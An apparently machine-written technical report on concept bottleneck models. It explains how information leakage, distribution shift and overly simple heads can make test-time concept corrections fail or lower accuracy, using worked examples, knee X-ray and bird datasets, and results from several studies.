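# Why correcting a leaky concept can fail to fix a concept bottleneck model's decision

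## What a concept bottleneck model is and what a correction does to it

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that reaches its decision in two stages. The first stage takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and estimates a list of properties that a person could check by eye, such as whether the wings are black or the beak is hooked. The second stage uses only that list to predict the species. Researchers call these properties concepts, and the training data includes labels for each concept as well as for the species. Two-stage classifiers like this existed for faces and animals by 2009, but networks that predicted the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with modern networks and found that it could now compete. Much of its appeal is that a person can edit the list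 of concepts. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, the user can overwrite that entry, and the second stage decides again.

### Two stages and three ways to train them

Let x be the input, c the vector of k true concept labels, and y the true task label. The encoder g turns x into k concept values, g(x), and the head f turns those values into the decision, f(g(x)). The concept values are the only path from x to the decision, hence the name "bottleneck". A designer can convert almost any network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to k units and adding a loss that pulls each unit towards its own concept. The concept labels are needed only during training.

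This report uses Koh and colleagues' main medical example, knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of patients who have osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard severity score that runs from 0 to 3 in their version. The ten concepts describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone at different places in the knee. Radiologists use these signs to assign the grade, so this is close to the best case for a concept bottleneck model.

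Training involves two losses. L_C measures how far the concept values lie from the true concept labels, and L_Y how far the decision lies from the true task label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- **Independent training.** The encoder minimises L_C(g(x), c) and the head separately minimises L_Y(f(c), y). The head therefore learns from true concepts only, although at test time it has to work with the encoder's estimates.
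- **Sequential training.** The encoder learns first, exactly as above. The head then minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so it learns from the outputs of a finished encoder.
- **Joint training.** Encoder and head together minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c).

As the concept weight λ shrinks to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no concepts, and as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knees and only 0.01 for a bird task. On the birds, joint training misclassified 19.9% of test images, against about 24% for the other two schemes and 17.5% for the same network without a concept loss. Joint training recovered most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck because the task loss could change the concept values. On the knees, the bottleneck hadn't reduced accuracy, and all three schemes did about as well as the ordinary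 network or slightly better.

### What passes from encoder to head

For a yes/no concept, the encoder first computes an unbounded score, called a logit. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts this score into a probability: a logit of 2 becomes 0.88 and a logit of −2 becomes 0.12. The head receives either the logit or the probability in a model with soft values, and only 0s and 1s in a model with hard values. In the hard models that Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez build in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, the head averages its decision over the possible combinations of 0s and 1s, weighting each by the probability the encoder assigns to it.

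This choice causes most of the problems described in later sections. A radiologist would read both 0.88 and 0.93 as "probably a bone spur", but nothing in the architecture prevents the head from treating them differently.

Some models, called hybrid CBMs, also give the head a residual channel, a set of extra values z that no concept label constrains. The decision is then f(g(x), z). Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* to capture task-relevant properties that nobody had labelled. Koh and colleagues had already seen that such a channel may also carry information about the labelled concepts, in which case nobody can cleanly change just one concept.

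### One correction on a knee X-ray

Suppose the encoder outputs 0.10 for "bone spur", 0.85 for "narrowed joint space" and 0.20 for "hardened bone" (the numbers are invented, and the concepts are simplified to yes/no). The head turns these into grade 1. A radiologist sees a spur on the film that the model missed and sets the first value to 1. The head runs again on (1, 0.85, 0.20) and returns grade 2.

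The encoder does not run again, so the other two concept values stay the same, even if the same faint shadow misled the encoder about all three. In a hybrid CBM, the residual values also stay the same. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines this operation for any set S of corrected concepts. The head receives the true label c_i if concept i is in S, and the encoder's estimate otherwise. The correction is full when S contains every labelled concept and partial when it leaves some out.

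An intervention overwrites a concept value at test time. The new value may be deliberately false, to test a "what if". A correction is an intervention that writes the true value. Either way, the edit happens inside the model and implies nothing about cause and effect in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling value can still improve the predicted grade.

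When a head takes logits, no exact logit corresponds to "true", because the sigmoid reaches 1 only at infinity. Koh and colleagues set the logit of a present concept to the 95th percentile of that logit's values over the training data, and the logit of an absent concept to the 5th. They called this method ad hoc. The head's input after a correction therefore depends on which percentiles the researchers chose.

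Concept bottleneck models are appealing for human oversight because judging the colour of a wing is easier than naming one species out of 200, and a doctor who disputes a grade can dispute the particular sign behind it. But corrections only help if true information tends to improve the decision. A radiologist who enters a correct finding and gets back a less accurate grade has not helped the patient, and may not notice because the concept list on the screen is now more accurate. Verghese and colleagues add that a model may have hundreds of concepts and no user will check them all, so most corrections in practice will be partial.

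### How researchers test corrections

In the standard test, a program called an oracle makes the corrections instead of a person. It copies the true concept labels of each test image into the model, first for one concept, then for two, and so on. After each step, the head runs again and the researchers record task accuracy over the whole test set. The intervention curve plots this accuracy against the number of corrected concepts, from none to all.

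For the knee data, Koh and colleagues fixed the order of corrections in advance. They corrected each concept alone on held-out data, ranked the concepts by how much the predicted grade improved, and followed that ranking on the test set. Two corrections reduced the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. For the bird data, they corrected concepts in random order and needed several corrections to get a large gain. A steep curve can therefore result from a well-chosen order as much as from a good model, so curves from different studies are hard to compare directly.

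Those birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), the dataset used in much of this research. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species and had online crowdworkers mark 312 yes/no attributes in 28 groups. Belly colour, for instance, is one group with 15 options. Researchers often correct a whole group at once. They reasonably assume that a person who looks at the belly will report its colour rather than answer 15 separate questions.

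Few studies use all 312 attributes. The crowdworkers often disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or rufous, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, gave every bird of that species the same labels, and kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had. Other studies use different subsets, some with as few as six attributes, so "accuracy on CUB" can refer to quite different problems. The species-level vote also means that the oracle sometimes copies in a label that is false of the bird in the picture, because males, females and juveniles of a species can look different. Caltech also warns on its dataset page that some of the photographs appear in ImageNet, the large image collection used to pretrain Koh and colleagues' encoder, so accuracy before any correction may look a little better than it should.

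The oracle simulates a person who never errs or tires, which real users don't match. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), 705 people classified either emails or sparrows, with varying amounts of help from a CBM that used six concepts. About a third of those who could edit concepts never did. Overall, the people who could edit changed 22% of the wrong concept values in the email task and 33% in the bird task, but they also changed 9% and 5% of the correct values, respectively. In the bird task, people were more accurate on the images where they intervened (88% against 79%), though this may partly be because keener participants intervened more. In the email task, intervening made no difference to accuracy.

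In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave a skin-disease model to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology, and a blackjack model to 104 lay people. The participants' edits often made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the models' decisions. The expert group is too small to support firm conclusions.

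A flat result with real users has at least two possible explanations. The users may have entered wrong values, or the head may have made poor use of correct ones. The oracle rules out the first, except where the labels themselves are wrong, so it is still better suited to the question here, even though its curves overstate the improvement a clinic would see.

### Leakage and incomplete concept sets

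Leakage is information in a concept's value, about the task or about other concepts, that the true concept label does not contain. Havasi and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so their true concept labels are identical. But if the encoder gives cats a slightly higher probability for fur than for tail, and dogs the reverse, the head can distinguish them by comparing the two numbers. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C_i be the true label of concept i, Ĉ_i the encoder's value for it, and Y the task label. Task leakage means I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y), so the value contains more information about the task label than the true concept label does. Inter-concept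 leakage means I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) for some other concept j, as when the value for "bone spur" also reflects how narrow the joint space is. With soft values, researchers can only estimate these quantities. Correcting "fur" to exactly 1 removes any other information that its old value encoded.

The fur-and-tail classifier's second defect is that its concepts are not enough to determine the label. A concept set is incomplete when knowing every labelled concept still leaves the task label uncertain. Verghese and colleagues write this as H(Y|C) > 0, where H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the concepts C are known. In a toy task from Mahinpei and colleagues, three independent quantities are each positive or negative with equal probability, and the task is to say whether at least two are positive, but only the first two are labelled. Those two determine the answer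 when they agree, but half the time they disagree, and the answer then depends on the unlabelled third, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. H(Y|C) is therefore half a bit, and no head that uses only the true labels can be right more than 75% of the time.

On CUB with species-level labels, the concept set is complete if no two species have the same list of attributes. Researchers can make it incomplete by withholding attributes, as Espinosa Zarlenga did to vary the number of training concepts. Concept sets for medical data are rarely complete, since nobody can list in advance every sign that matters.

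Both Havasi and colleagues and Espinosa Zarlenga use a slightly different measure of incompleteness, I(Y; X|C), which is the information about the task that the input still holds once the concepts are known. The two measures are related by H(Y|C) = I(Y; X|C) + H(Y|X, C). The last term is the uncertainty that remains even when the image is known, for instance because two radiologists would grade the same film differently. Leaked information and residual channels can make up for I(Y; X|C) but not for any of H(Y|X, C).

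## How the head comes to depend on more than the concept

The concept loss pulls each value towards its true label, but it barely distinguishes values that are already close. For a knee with a bone spur, the usual penalty is 0.105 if the encoder outputs 0.90 and 0.030 if it outputs 0.97. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to training, which teaches an ordinary CBM to predict the concept from its value but doesn't make the value predictable from the concept. Two images with the same true concept label can therefore have different values, and if the difference correlates with the task label, the head can use it. In joint training, the task loss creates such differences. In sequential training, they are a by-product of learning the concept, and the head learns to use them afterwards.

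### How the task loss moves a concept value

A joint model might have one yes/no concept, "bone spur", and one yes/no task, "severe arthritis". The encoder computes a logit s, the concept value is ĉ = σ(s), and the head predicts ŷ = σ(w·ĉ + b), where w and b are learned numbers. Both losses are cross-entropies, so each is −ln of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.

Training moves s in whichever direction lowers the total loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to s shows where the value will go. For a sigmoid with cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the logit is the prediction minus the label. The concept loss therefore contributes λ(ĉ − c). The task loss contributes ŷ − y at the head's own score, w·ĉ + b. The chain rule carries this back to s with two more factors: w, the effect of ĉ on that score, and ĉ(1 − ĉ), the effect of s on ĉ. Together:

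∂L/∂s = λ(ĉ − c) + (ŷ − y)·w·ĉ·(1 − ĉ)

The true concept label appears only in the first term. The second term moves the concept value towards whatever would improve the decision.

For most images the two terms agree. If the spur is present and the arthritis is severe (c = 1, y = 1, with w positive), both are negative and training pushes ĉ towards 1. They conflict for a knee that has a spur but no severe arthritis (c = 1, y = 0). The derivative is then

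(1 − ĉ)·(w·ŷ·ĉ − λ)

which is zero inside the range when ĉ = λ/(w·ŷ). Below that point training raises the value, and above it training lowers the value, so it settles there and not at 1. Since ŷ itself depends on ĉ, the solution has to come from a numerical search.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that w = 4 and b = −2. With λ = 3, the value settles at about 0.90, where the upward pull of the concept loss and the downward pull of the task loss are both 0.30. With λ = 1, it settles at 0.50, which no longer indicates whether there is a spur. The value goes all the way to 1 only when λ exceeds about 3.5, which is w·ŷ at ĉ = 1.

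The case λ = 3 is more troubling because the problem doesn't show up in concept accuracy. Both knees have a spur, and the model predicts a spur in both, with values of 1 and 0.90, so its concept accuracy is perfect. But if half of the knees with spurs have severe arthritis, the value identifies exactly which ones, which the true label "spur" can't do. Within this group, that is one bit of task leakage under Espinosa Zarlenga's definition.

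The calculation lets ĉ vary freely for each image, whereas a real encoder shares its weights across all images and can separate the two groups only if their pixels differ in some usable way. It also keeps the head fixed, whereas in practice the head trains at the same time, and a steeper head can make better use of the split between the values once it has begun. Doubling the slope (w = 8, b = −4) lowers the value at λ = 3 from 0.90 to 0.58, so the protection a given concept weight provides depends on the head's slope.

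Passing logits to the head makes the problem worse because it removes the factor ĉ(1 − ĉ), which otherwise weakens the task loss's gradient as ĉ nears 0 or 1. The derivative becomes λ(ĉ − c) + (ŷ − y)·w. With w = 1 and b = 0, ĉ for the knee with a spur but no severe arthritis settles at λ/(λ + 1), which is 0.75 for λ = 3, 0.91 for λ = 10, and below 1 for any finite concept weight λ.

In all these cases the distortion depends on ŷ − y, the remaining error in the decision. If the true concepts determine the answer and the head can compute it, that error can shrink without distorted concept values. The conflict becomes serious when the head would give a wrong answer even with correct concepts.

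### Joint models with too few concepts

Withholding concepts creates that situation. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained ten versions of the knee X-ray model, each with only one of its ten concepts. They compared these with a "concept oracle", a head that receives only the true value of the one concept. One sign of arthritis is a poor guide to the overall grade, and the oracle's typical error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade. The single-concept joint models (λ = 1) had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. The joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so joint models predicted the grade almost as accurately from one number labelled with a single finding as from ten.

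The true value of the tenth concept was one of the two least informative, with an oracle error of 0.80, yet the joint model that used this concept had the lowest error of all the one-concept models, 0.44. Most of the information the head got from the predicted value therefore can't have been about the concept.

Mahinpei and colleagues ran a similar test a month later on their toy task with an unlabelled third concept, where the two true labels allow at most 75% accuracy. Jointly trained CBMs with the same two concepts exceeded 90% for every λ up to 0.1. At λ = 0.1, each of the two values still predicted its own concept almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But each value also predicted the third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75, because the encoder had spread information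 about that concept across both values.

They then added a third, unlabelled value to see whether the missing third concept would move there. It didn't reliably. Across repeated runs, the extra value predicted it with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, while the two labelled values still predicted it at about 0.68 and 0.69. A residual channel gives the information another route, but the gradient on the labelled values stays the same until the task error is gone, and nothing in the loss favours either route. Even with all three concepts labelled, each value predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of around 0.65, although the concepts were independent in the data.

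Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to estimate how strongly each pixel influenced the concept values. For "wing pattern" the maps covered the entire bird, and for "leg colour" they missed the leg. This is weak evidence of leakage, because the maps looked much the same for independently trained models, whose encoders never receive a task gradient. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspect that saliency methods may be ill-suited to showing which pixels a concept depends on. The labels are set at the species level, so an encoder can get "leg colour" right by recognising the species from the whole bird, which could also explain the maps.

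Their comparison of which concepts mattered to the decision bears more directly on the head. On the bird data, they computed how much each concept mattered to each model's output and checked how well this matched its importance in the oracle. The match (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for the sequential model and only 0.24 for the joint one. The joint head was using the concepts differently from a head that had learned from true labels.

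### Leakage without a task gradient

Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training. In sequential training, the encoder is finished before the task loss appears, so they saw no incentive for it to store task information. They judged the sequential one-concept knee models similar to the oracle. But those models had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the tenth, with differences of up to 0.09 of a grade, which hints that sequential training can leak too. This matters more now because most of the newer architectures surveyed in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) are trained sequentially.

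Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, give a simple example of how a concept's predicted value can carry task information that its label does not. They scattered points on a plane in four clouds. The two lower clouds lack the concept and the two upper ones have it. In each pair, one cloud has task label 0 and the other 1, so the concept label is useless for the task. An encoder that learns the concept separates the pairs with a roughly horizontal line, and a point's logit moves further from zero as its distance from that line increases. The clouds are centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. If the logit equals the height, the concept values at the centres are 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and the matching task labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1.

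No task gradient has affected these values. They differ because a probability computed from the input varies with the input, and the concept loss does not flatten the variation on either side of the line. The head then trains on the finished values. Any head flexible enough to follow the alternating pattern can lower its loss by treating 0.12 and 0.27 differently, so it learns to. The one-weight head from the previous calculation could not, because its output can only rise or only fall as the value increases. Lockhart and colleagues used a head that looks up the three most similar training examples. It reached 85.6% accuracy with soft values and 49.5% with hard ones.

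Some of this variation reflects real uncertainty about the concept. In another of their datasets, every point with task label 0 lies in a region where the concept is impossible to determine, so the encoder's uncertainty is a good clue to the label. Accuracy there was 99.7% with soft values and 51.9% with hard values. The definition of leakage includes this case too, even though the soft values correctly express uncertainty about the concept.

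Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the effect on images in 2021. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both were false for every remaining image. A second network then had to decide from the two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, it should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%. The encoder gives a slightly higher probability for "is a 4" to images that look more like a 4, and this resemblance correlates (−0.72) with position along the main direction in which the digits vary. That position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with 3s and 4s and their own type of head, and got 67.3% with soft values and 50.5% with hard ones.

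A sceptic could object that "is a 4" has something to do with being even. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore also tried concepts that mean nothing. They kept only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, with 500 images of each for training and as many for testing. For each concept they drew a random flat boundary through the space of pixel values and labelled every image by the side it fell on. One network learned these labels, and a second learned odd or even from its outputs. The results are averages over ten runs:

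| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that saw the pixels directly reached 99%. The middle column shows that even with hard values, enough meaningless yes/no questions describe an image fairly well. That information is in the concepts' true labels, so it isn't leakage in the sense used here. Leakage accounts for the gap between the columns, which widens from about 3 points to 14.

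The amount of extra information that reaches the head also depends on engineering choices unrelated to the concepts. In a further experiment with sequential training, Mahinpei and colleagues used points on a plane with three mutually exclusive concepts. The head reached 74.5% task accuracy with the true concept labels and 95.9% with the encoder's unbounded outputs, even though the encoder picked the wrong concept 13% of the time. Passing the same outputs through a sigmoid lowered accuracy to 89.5%, because the sigmoid distorted the layout of the points and made the head's problem harder.

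The random-concept result has a recent counterpart at much larger scale. Many newer CBMs replace human concept labels with scores from a vision-language model, which rates how well a picture matches a phrase, and the encoder learns to reproduce those scores. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) shows that such models exceed 85% accuracy on a 100-class photo task even when the "concepts" are random strings of letters or vocabulary from Roman law. This happens because the encoder multiplies the image features by a matrix W_c and the head multiplies the result by a matrix W_f. The product W_f·W_c is a single matrix, so with enough concepts the model is an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are called. When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the encoder, using random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points. That is still far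 above the 1% expected from guessing, and they say that the leakage in their improved models needs further study.

Ordinary evaluation misses leakage because it tends to leave task accuracy intact or raise it, and concept accuracy can stay high. Debole and colleagues test for leakage, starting with the concepts whose true labels correlate least with the task. They train one simple classifier on the true labels of those concepts and another on the predicted values. If the second classifier does better, the predicted values must contain information that the labels do not.

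Independent training is the exception among the three schemes. Its encoder is the same as in sequential training, so the encoder's values contain the same extra information, but the head is trained only on true labels and cannot learn what a 0.12 or a 0.27 goes with. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that it might be the only scheme that delivers the promised benefits of CBMs. The head still receives values between 0 and 1 at test time, but its response to them comes from interpolation that the task loss has not shaped.

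### Four conditions that increase leakage

The experiments from 2021 and 2022 each isolate one cause, often in a toy problem. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) looked for the main causes more systematically, measuring leakage with two scores based on mutual information. They tested four conditions: weak concept supervision, concept values that can hold too much information, an incomplete concept set, and a head too simple for the task.

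They illustrate the effect with a task in which the answer is yes if either of two concepts is true. Among images with the same label for a concept, the learned values for that concept form separate groups according to the answer. When the first concept is false, the answer may still be yes because of the second, and for those images the gradient of the task loss pushes the first concept's learned value up. When both concepts are false, it pushes that value down. The first concept's value therefore comes to reflect the second concept as well. The two concepts completely determine the answer here, and a weighted sum is enough to compute it, so having a complete set of concepts does not alone prevent a split when the concept loss is weak.

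Weak supervision means a small λ, and its effect follows from the derivation above. But raising λ only brings joint training closer to sequential training, so the leakage that arises without a task gradient remains.

A concept value is over-expressive when it can hold more information than a yes/no label requires. A probability can hold more than a 0 or 1, and a vector can hold more still. Concept Embedding Models, which represent each concept by a vector, leak task information by design. Parisini and colleagues found that these models also leak information between concepts.

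An incomplete concept set had the most consistent effect, increasing leakage in 14 of the 15 classes of model that Parisini and colleagues compared. This agrees with the result of the toy task that was missing its third concept, and Havasi and colleagues had already named an insufficient concept set as a cause of leakage. The count doesn't measure how much leakage increased.

A head too simple for the task increased leakage in 7 of 9 classes. This cause is easy to overlook because designers often choose a simple head, typically a weighted sum, so that people can read its weights. If the answer is yes only when exactly one of two concepts is true, no weighted sum of the true labels with a single threshold gets all four combinations right. But the encoder can adjust its concept values so that one does. In an invented example, the encoder outputs (0, 0) when neither concept is true, (1, 0.4)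 or (0.4, 1) when one is, and (0.6, 0.6) when both are. Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. The sums are 0, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.2, so a head that answers yes above 1.3 is always right. With the true labels, the sums would be 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the same head would be wrong in three of the four cases.

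## Why a true value can leave the decision wrong or make it worse

The head in the last example was too simple to compute the answer from true labels, but a correction can also make the decision worse when the head could easily have learned the task from them.

### A correct value that spoils a correct decision

In a hypothetical example, two yes/no concepts, c₁ and c₂, have four equally likely combinations, and the right answer y is 1 if at least one concept is present. The encoder's value for c₁, written ĉ₁, is 0.05 when both concepts are absent, 0.45 when only c₂ is present, and 0.95 whenever c₁ is present. Its value for c₂, written ĉ₂, is always on the correct side of 0.5. The head uses only ĉ₁ and outputs 1 when ĉ₁ exceeds 0.25.

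| True concepts (c₁, c₂) | Right answer | ĉ₁ | Decision | ĉ₁ after correcting c₁ | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before correction, concept accuracy and task accuracy are both 100%. Setting c₁ to its true value lowers task accuracy to 75%, and correcting c₂ as well leaves it there. A head trained on true concepts could have reached 100%, for instance by outputting 1 whenever c₁ + c₂ exceeds 0.5.

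The value 0.45 correctly indicates that c₁ is absent, but it also encodes that c₂ is present. The true label of c₁ contains 0.31 bits about the answer, while ĉ₁ contains all 0.81 bits, so the task leakage is half a bit, which the correction removes. As the gradient derivation showed, joint training with a small concept weight can produce such a model. Once ĉ₁ determines the answer, using ĉ₂ no longer lowers the task loss.

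A user who sees only whether each concept is present or absent would read "absent, present" both before and after the correction. The only change they would see is the decision going from right to wrong.

Parisini and colleagues trained models on generated data for this same either-or task. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of ĉ₁ resembled the answer more than the concept, and this model responded worst to corrections among the three they compared. A model with hard values became more accurate with every correction. They also trained joint models on images of coloured 3D shapes, with six concepts and 12 classes. With λ = 0.01, concept accuracy and task accuracy were both 100%, but correcting every concept lowered task accuracy to about 33%. With λ = 0.1, both accuracies were also 100%, and correcting every concept did not lower task accuracy.

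The either-or model's decision can also stay wrong after a user enters true values. Suppose another image has true labels (0, 1), and the encoder outputs 0.10 for c₁ and 0.30 for c₂, so it has missed c₂. The head outputs 0, which is wrong. A user sets c₂ to 1, but the decision stays wrong because the head doesn't use that value. Setting c₁ to its true value of 0 doesn't help either. The only edit that produces the right decision is setting c₁ to 1, which is false for this image.

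### Erased, ignored and unfamiliar values

In the table, the correction failed because it erased information that the head was using. On the image with the missed concept, it failed because the head's output doesn't depend on the corrected value. A correction can also fail because the new value, or its combination with the other values, is unlike any in the head's training data. Training constrains the head's output only near that data, so the output may be wrong elsewhere.

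Unfamiliar values can cause failures without any leakage. Suppose an encoder always outputs 0.3 for an absent concept and 0.7 for a present one. Each value contains the same information as the true label. The task this time is to output 1 only if both concepts are present, and the head outputs 1 when the two values add up to more than 1.2. The possible sums are 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, so every decision is right. If a user corrects the first concept from 0.7 to 1 on an input that has only that concept, the sum becomes 1.3 and the head wrongly outputs 1. Correcting the first concept on every input lowers task accuracy to 75%, the same as in the leaky model.

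When the second concept is corrected too, the leaky model stays at 75%, but the model without leakage returns to 100%. That model's head handles two exact values correctly and fails only on a mixture of exact and estimated values, a problem that removing leakage would not fix.

*TRACE* (2026), which describes a CBM for judging how brain tumours respond to treatment, calls a version of this problem a known failure mode. The head adapts to systematic errors in the encoder's estimates, so correct values no longer match the values it learned from. For example, if an encoder consistently reports a narrowing of 3 as 2, the head learns to treat 2 as severe, and a radiologist who enters the correct 3 may push the decision too far. Such a consistent error need not involve leakage, because the head can recover the true value from the estimate. In a hybrid CBM, a corrected concept can also conflict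 with the residual values, which Verghese and colleagues hold fixed when they define harm from a correction.

A head may also ignore a concept for reasons other than leakage. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of robots of two fictional types, distinguished by body parts such as the shape of the feet. One relevant part, the knees, was so hard to see that the encoder detected it no better than chance. The researchers added a rule that the head's weight for "has knees" could not be negative. The true weight was negative, so training set it to zero. This made the model more accurate before any correction, because the head no longer used a value that was pure noise. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the rule.

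In that experiment the researchers set the weight to zero themselves, but sequential or joint training could also produce a weight near zero. If the encoder's value for a concept is right only half the time and contains no other useful information, using it doesn't improve the head's predictions. The concepts that the encoder recognises worst, where a person's help would be most valuable, may therefore also have the least influence on the decision.

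Skirzyński and colleagues observed a related problem in ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a vector. A correction replaces this vector with a learned one for "present" or "absent". ProbCBM learns those two vectors by matching them to the encoder's detections, so they end up nearly identical when the encoder cannot recognise the concept. A correction then hardly changes the head's input. In a version of the robot task where 87.5% of robots belong to one type, ProbCBM assigned every robot to that type, and correcting one concept left its accuracy at 87.5%. Correcting one concept in a standard CBM with a head trained on true concepts raised accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%.

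### The first failed correction, on knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues reported a failed correction in 2020, a year before Margeloiu and colleagues and Mahinpei and colleagues published their leakage experiments. Corrections brought large gains on the knee X-rays, with one exception. When the oracle wrote true values into a joint model trained with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, the model's error rose slightly.

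Koh and colleagues attributed the result to poor alignment between this model's concept values and the true concepts. Leaked information would fit that description, and so would a difference in scale, because a weak concept loss does little to keep the encoder's numbers in the same range as the radiologists' scores. The result shows that true values can make decisions worse, but not which kind of misalignment was responsible.

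They also found that the independently trained model had a slightly higher error than the sequential and joint models with no corrections (0.435 against 0.418 for both), but the lowest error of the three with all ten concepts corrected. They attributed this trade-off to distribution shift, a difference between the values a head is trained on and the values it later receives. The independent head is trained on true concepts, so the shift occurs when it receives the encoder's estimates. The sequential and joint heads are trained on those estimates, so the shift occurs when they receive true values.

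For the knee data, Koh and colleagues rescaled each concept to a standard deviation of 1, and their encoders had a typical error of about 0.53 on that scale. Estimates that minimise squared error vary less than the quantity they estimate, so the predictions should have a standard deviation of roughly √(1 − 0.53²) = 0.85, compared with 1 for the true values. True values therefore reach extremes that a sequential or joint head seldom received in training.

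But leakage would produce the same ranking of training schemes, because only sequential and joint heads can learn to use the extra information that a correction erases. The comparison is good evidence that heads trained on estimates handle corrections less well, but it can't show whether the cause is the erased information or the unfamiliar values.

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, also found that corrections generally worked best with independent training. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs with expert concept labels, corrections increased the task error of the sequential and joint models, regardless of the rule used to choose the concepts. They suspected that the concept set was too limited and that leakage might be involved. Consistent with this, correcting all the concepts reduced the error to zero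 on the CUB birds but left it at around 29% on SkinCon.

Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped their knee models less when they replaced the three-layer head with a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum. Accuracy before correction was about the same. The difference appeared even with independent training, where the head had learned from true values and so corrections didn't introduce a shift. The result puzzled them, and they left the cause open.

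Once all ten concepts are corrected, an independent model's only remaining error is its head's error on true concepts. Leakage and unfamiliar values can no longer affect it, so if the linear head is still worse, it must have learned a poorer rule from the same true labels. The encoder's mistakes could have hidden this difference before correction.

Parisini and colleagues measured how large such a limit can be, using three artificial tasks in which the concepts fully determine the answer but a weighted sum of them cannot compute it exactly. Linear heads trained on true labels reached 69%, 81% and 86% accuracy. Even full correction could not raise a model with one of these heads above that head's accuracy. In sequential and joint models, a head that is too simple also encourages leakage, which may add to the problem.

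### What to write in place of a logit

In Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, the heads of the sequential and joint models took logits as input, so the oracle set a corrected concept's logit to the 95th percentile if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent.

When an attribute is rare, the 5th percentile is a more extreme value for "absent" than the 95th is for "present". Suppose the encoder ranks every bird that has an attribute above every bird that lacks it. On average, an attribute in the set is present about one time in ten. For such an attribute, the 95th percentile is the median logit among birds that have it, a typical "present" value, while the 5th percentile is lower than the logits of about 94% of the birds that lack it. For the rarest attributes in the set, present in only 5% of the species, the 95th percentile falls on the boundary between the two groups, so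 a correction to "present" uses one of the weakest "present" values in the training data.

The oracle corrects a whole group at once, so a wing-colour correction sets one colour's logit to a typical "present" value and all the others to an extreme "absent" value. Each value occurs in the training data on its own, but the combination may not.

A more basic objection to the percentile rule is that a true concept label doesn't determine a logit, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* points out. Two birds with black wings can have quite different logits for "black wing", and the rule replaces both with the same number. If the difference helped the head tell the species apart, the correction erases it, whichever percentile is used. Some later methods don't build in a single rule. The training procedure in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for example,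 takes the strategy for modifying concept values as an input.

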